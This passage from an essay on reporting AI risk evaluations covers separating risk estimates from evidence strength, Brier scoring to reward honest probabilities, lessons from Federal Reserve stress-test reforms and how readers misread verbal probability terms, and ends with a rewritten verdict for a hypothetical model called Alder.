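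A report can also state the level of risk and the strength of the evidence separately. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it would have been clearer to report separately that the risk still seemed very low and that the evidence had become weaker. Medical guideline writers already do this with a system called GRADE. They rate their certainty in the evidence at one of four levels, separately from the size of a treatment's effect.

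Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that AI evaluators could use to rate their evidence. They think that current audits reach the lowest level at best and that the top two are not yet feasible, so evaluators would have to report for some time that their evidence is modest. They also propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion if one of them fails, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

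Reporting the risk estimate separately from the strength of the evidence stops a reader from mistaking thin evidence for strong evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger. An evaluator could abuse this format by rating all its evidence weak, so that no finding could look badly wrong. A developer might prefer weak tests if "low risk, weak evidence" were enough for a release. The decision rule can remove that incentive by requiring both a low risk estimate and at least moderate evidence before a model passes.

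Adding thresholds helps readers who want an instruction but have different stakes. In the earlier example, thresholds at 1, 5 and 15% served a software firm, a hospital and a manufacturer as well as the exact probability did. But developers will try to land just below whichever threshold matters most to them, so each new one is another point at which they may pressure the evaluator. Adding thresholds also doesn't reduce bias, which limits the number of credible messages in Crawford and Sobel's theory. More thresholds are worth adding when the only problem is that the verdict has too few categories.

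Secrecy can justify two versions of a report, one for the regulator and one for the public. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. If both versions kept that structure, the public one could omit a dangerous laboratory method and still include the probability and the main reasons for it. A developer could try to make the public version more reassuring than the full one. For example, Anthropic publicly described a research speed-up as less than twofold, while its private report gave a best estimate just below twofold. A regulator with both versions could insist that the figures match.

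Evaluators may write more frankly for a regulator than for the public. But the developer normally reads the full report too, so reporting privately to a regulator is more help to an evaluator who fears public embarrassment than to one who fears losing the client.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A reluctant evaluator will say more only if someone changes what it gains from honesty. A proper scoring rule does this for forecasters, using a formula that gives them their best average score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

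Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that an outside team will get a model to complete a certain attack within six months. The table shows what the evaluator can expect from different reports.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average, given a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
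| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

An evaluator gets the lowest average score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes q and reports r, its average score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The choice of r doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only if r equals q.

Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared difference between the forecast and the outcome, an evaluator who believed the probability was 30% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Evaluators would then round every probability below 50% down to 0% and every higher one up to 100%, which would turn their forecasts into pass-fail verdicts.

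Scoring rules work badly for forecasts of catastrophes. An evaluator who believes the chance is 4% and reports 1% adds only 0.0009 to its average Brier score, and readers hope the event never happens. Forecasts of intermediate events are more useful. An evaluator could predict whether a model will pass a certain test when someone reruns it with ten times the computing budget, or whether a larger trial will find that novices' success doubles. These predictions will be settled within months, and many of the events have probabilities well above zero.

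Luck still matters when there are few questions. Suppose two evaluators correctly believe that each of ten independent events has a 30% chance of happening. One reports 30% every time and the other reports 10%. The honest evaluator will get the better total score only about 62% of the time. With 50 events, this rises to about 92%.

The rewards must also be large enough. Suppose a regulator deducts $10,000 times the Brier score from an evaluator's fee. An evaluator that believes the probability is 30% but reports 10% loses $400 on average, which is too little to make it risk losing a developer's next contract if that contract is worth a million dollars. The regulator also shouldn't hire only the evaluator with the best score, because evaluators in a winner-takes-all contest can benefit from making extreme forecasts and hoping for luck.

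Evaluators can gain an unfair advantage by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose them. The questions should also be about events that a warning can't prevent, such as a rerun the regulator has already scheduled.

### Bank stress tests after pass-fail

The Federal Reserve has tried several combinations of reports and decisions. In 2009, during the financial crisis, it tested whether 19 of the most important American financial institutions had enough capital to survive a worse recession. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. Ten needed to raise a total of $75 billion more, and nine of them raised their share from private investors within six months. Barr, then at the Treasury, thinks publishing each bank's results helped restore confidence, although government support for the banks also mattered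 a great deal.

The Fed's bank stress tests became yearly and included a pass-fail decision. If a bank's capital would fall below the minimum in an imagined recession, the Fed could object to the bank's plans and restrict its payments to shareholders. The Fed also published figures for individual banks, so the tests combined a graded report with a binary decision.

In 2020 the Fed also replaced the pass-fail decision with a graded requirement. It stopped objecting on the basis of quantitative results and gave each bank its own "stress capital buffer". The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) defines the buffer as the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. The buffer is at least 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets and is added to a minimum capital requirement of 4.5%.

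Suppose two banks both start with capital of 12% and plan dividends of 0.5%. In the test, one bank's capital falls to 8.6% and the other's to 5%. Both stay above the 4.5% minimum, so a simple pass-fail test would pass both. Under the new rule, the first needs a buffer of 3.9%, for a total of 8.4%, and the second needs a buffer of 7.5%, for a total of 12%. A bank that falls below its total faces limits on payments to shareholders that tighten as its capital falls, and in the bottom quarter of its buffer it can't make any without the Fed's permission.

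The new requirements varied widely. regreport.info's *New capital requirements for largest banks range from 13.7% to 7%* (2020) gives a median of 8.5% for the first 34 banks. Because the buffer has a minimum of 2.5%, it still doesn't distinguish among the safest banks. In the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2024), State Street and Regions both have the minimum, while Wells Fargo has 3.7% and the American arm of UBS has 9.3%. The requirement also applies every day, whereas the old system, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, judged a bank's plans at a single point in time and let its capital fall, within limits, before the next test.

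It is hard to say whether the change made banks safer. The Federal Reserve (2020) estimated that required capital would rise by $11 billion, or 1%. According to regreport.info's *Fed sets final rule for 'stress capital buffer,' issues 2020 CCAR instructions* (2020), Lael Brainard, a Fed governor who voted against the rule, expected it to fall by $60 billion, or 5%. The rule also dropped the assumption that banks would make all their planned payments to shareholders during the recession, so its effects on capital can't be attributed to the graded buffer alone.

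AI evaluators can learn more from the later disputes. Once a slightly worse result could raise a bank's requirement, banks had more reason to contest the details. In December 2024, trade associations sued the Fed over the secrecy of its models and scenarios. In 2025, Morgan Stanley asked for a smaller buffer, and the Federal Reserve (2025) had to publish that year's requirements without including the bank's.

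The Fed responded to the lawsuit by proposing to publish its models and invite comments on them every year. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objected that banks would complain only about the parts that raised their requirements, so the test would weaken over time. He calculated that three of the revised models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. According to the Fed's proposal, changes to a fourth model, which projects banks' revenue, would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

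In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing buffers until 2027 while it reformed the test (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). That September it approved the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, which makes the requirement steadier but slower to reflect new risks. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 6%, its buffer will rise only to 4.5% in the first year.

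Barr, who cast the vote against, would separate the test from the requirement. The Fed would keep testing banks and publishing the results, but it would set capital requirements mainly by general rules and raise them to make up for the lost buffers. He concedes that these requirements would fit individual banks less well. His is the losing side's account, and banking groups argue that public comment makes the test more accurate. Still, the dispute suggests a practical rule for AI. An evaluator can report risk in fine detail while the consequences for the developer change at only a few fixed points. The evaluator and developer then have less reason to fight over every percentage point.

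People also still read the test as pass or fail after the reform. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for a Chinese financial news site about the September vote, 鲍 reported that all the large banks had "passed" in 2026. Readers may likewise make up their own verdict if evaluators don't provide one.

### What readers think "unlikely" means

Evaluators who want to give more than a verdict often use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, but people can mean very different probabilities by the same words. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, discovered this in 1951, after an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

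Official definitions don't solve the problem, partly because they differ. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as a chance of 5 to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as 0 to 10%. Even a reader who knew both scales couldn't tell whether an AI company that called a catastrophe "very unlikely" meant 15% or 0.1%.

Most readers know neither scale. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers took the probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. When numerical ranges appeared beside the terms, readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished better between the terms.

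Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numbers appear beside them in the sentence. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. Among those who saw only the words, interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time on average. Among those who also saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Neither a table that opened in a new window nor a note that appeared when people pointed at the words made a substantial difference. An AI developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to miss the definitions.

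About a third of the interpretations were wrong even when the sentence included the numbers. The familiar words are also least useful for the small risks that AI evaluators most need to describe. A 0.1% and a 1% chance of catastrophe are both "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although the second is ten times the first. Evaluators who can tell such risks apart need to give the numbers.

### One verdict rewritten

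The evaluators of Alder wrote only that it "does not reach the threshold". Their findings would fit into a short paragraph, which would leave the developer's decision unchanged but would let an insurer that acts at a 20% chance see that it should demand extra safeguards:

> The best estimate of Alder's effect is below the threshold, so the developer does not have to add safeguards. The threshold is a doubling of novices' success compared with internet search alone. In a trial of 120 novices, Alder multiplied success by 1.5 (95% range 0.6 to 4). The chance of a true doubling is about 28%. The evidence is weak because only 15 novices succeeded, and two of six biologists noticed help that the trial did not measure. A repeat with 400 novices has a 30% chance of finding a doubling. This verdict expires on 1 June, or sooner if the developer gives Alder new tools. The regulator has the full methods.
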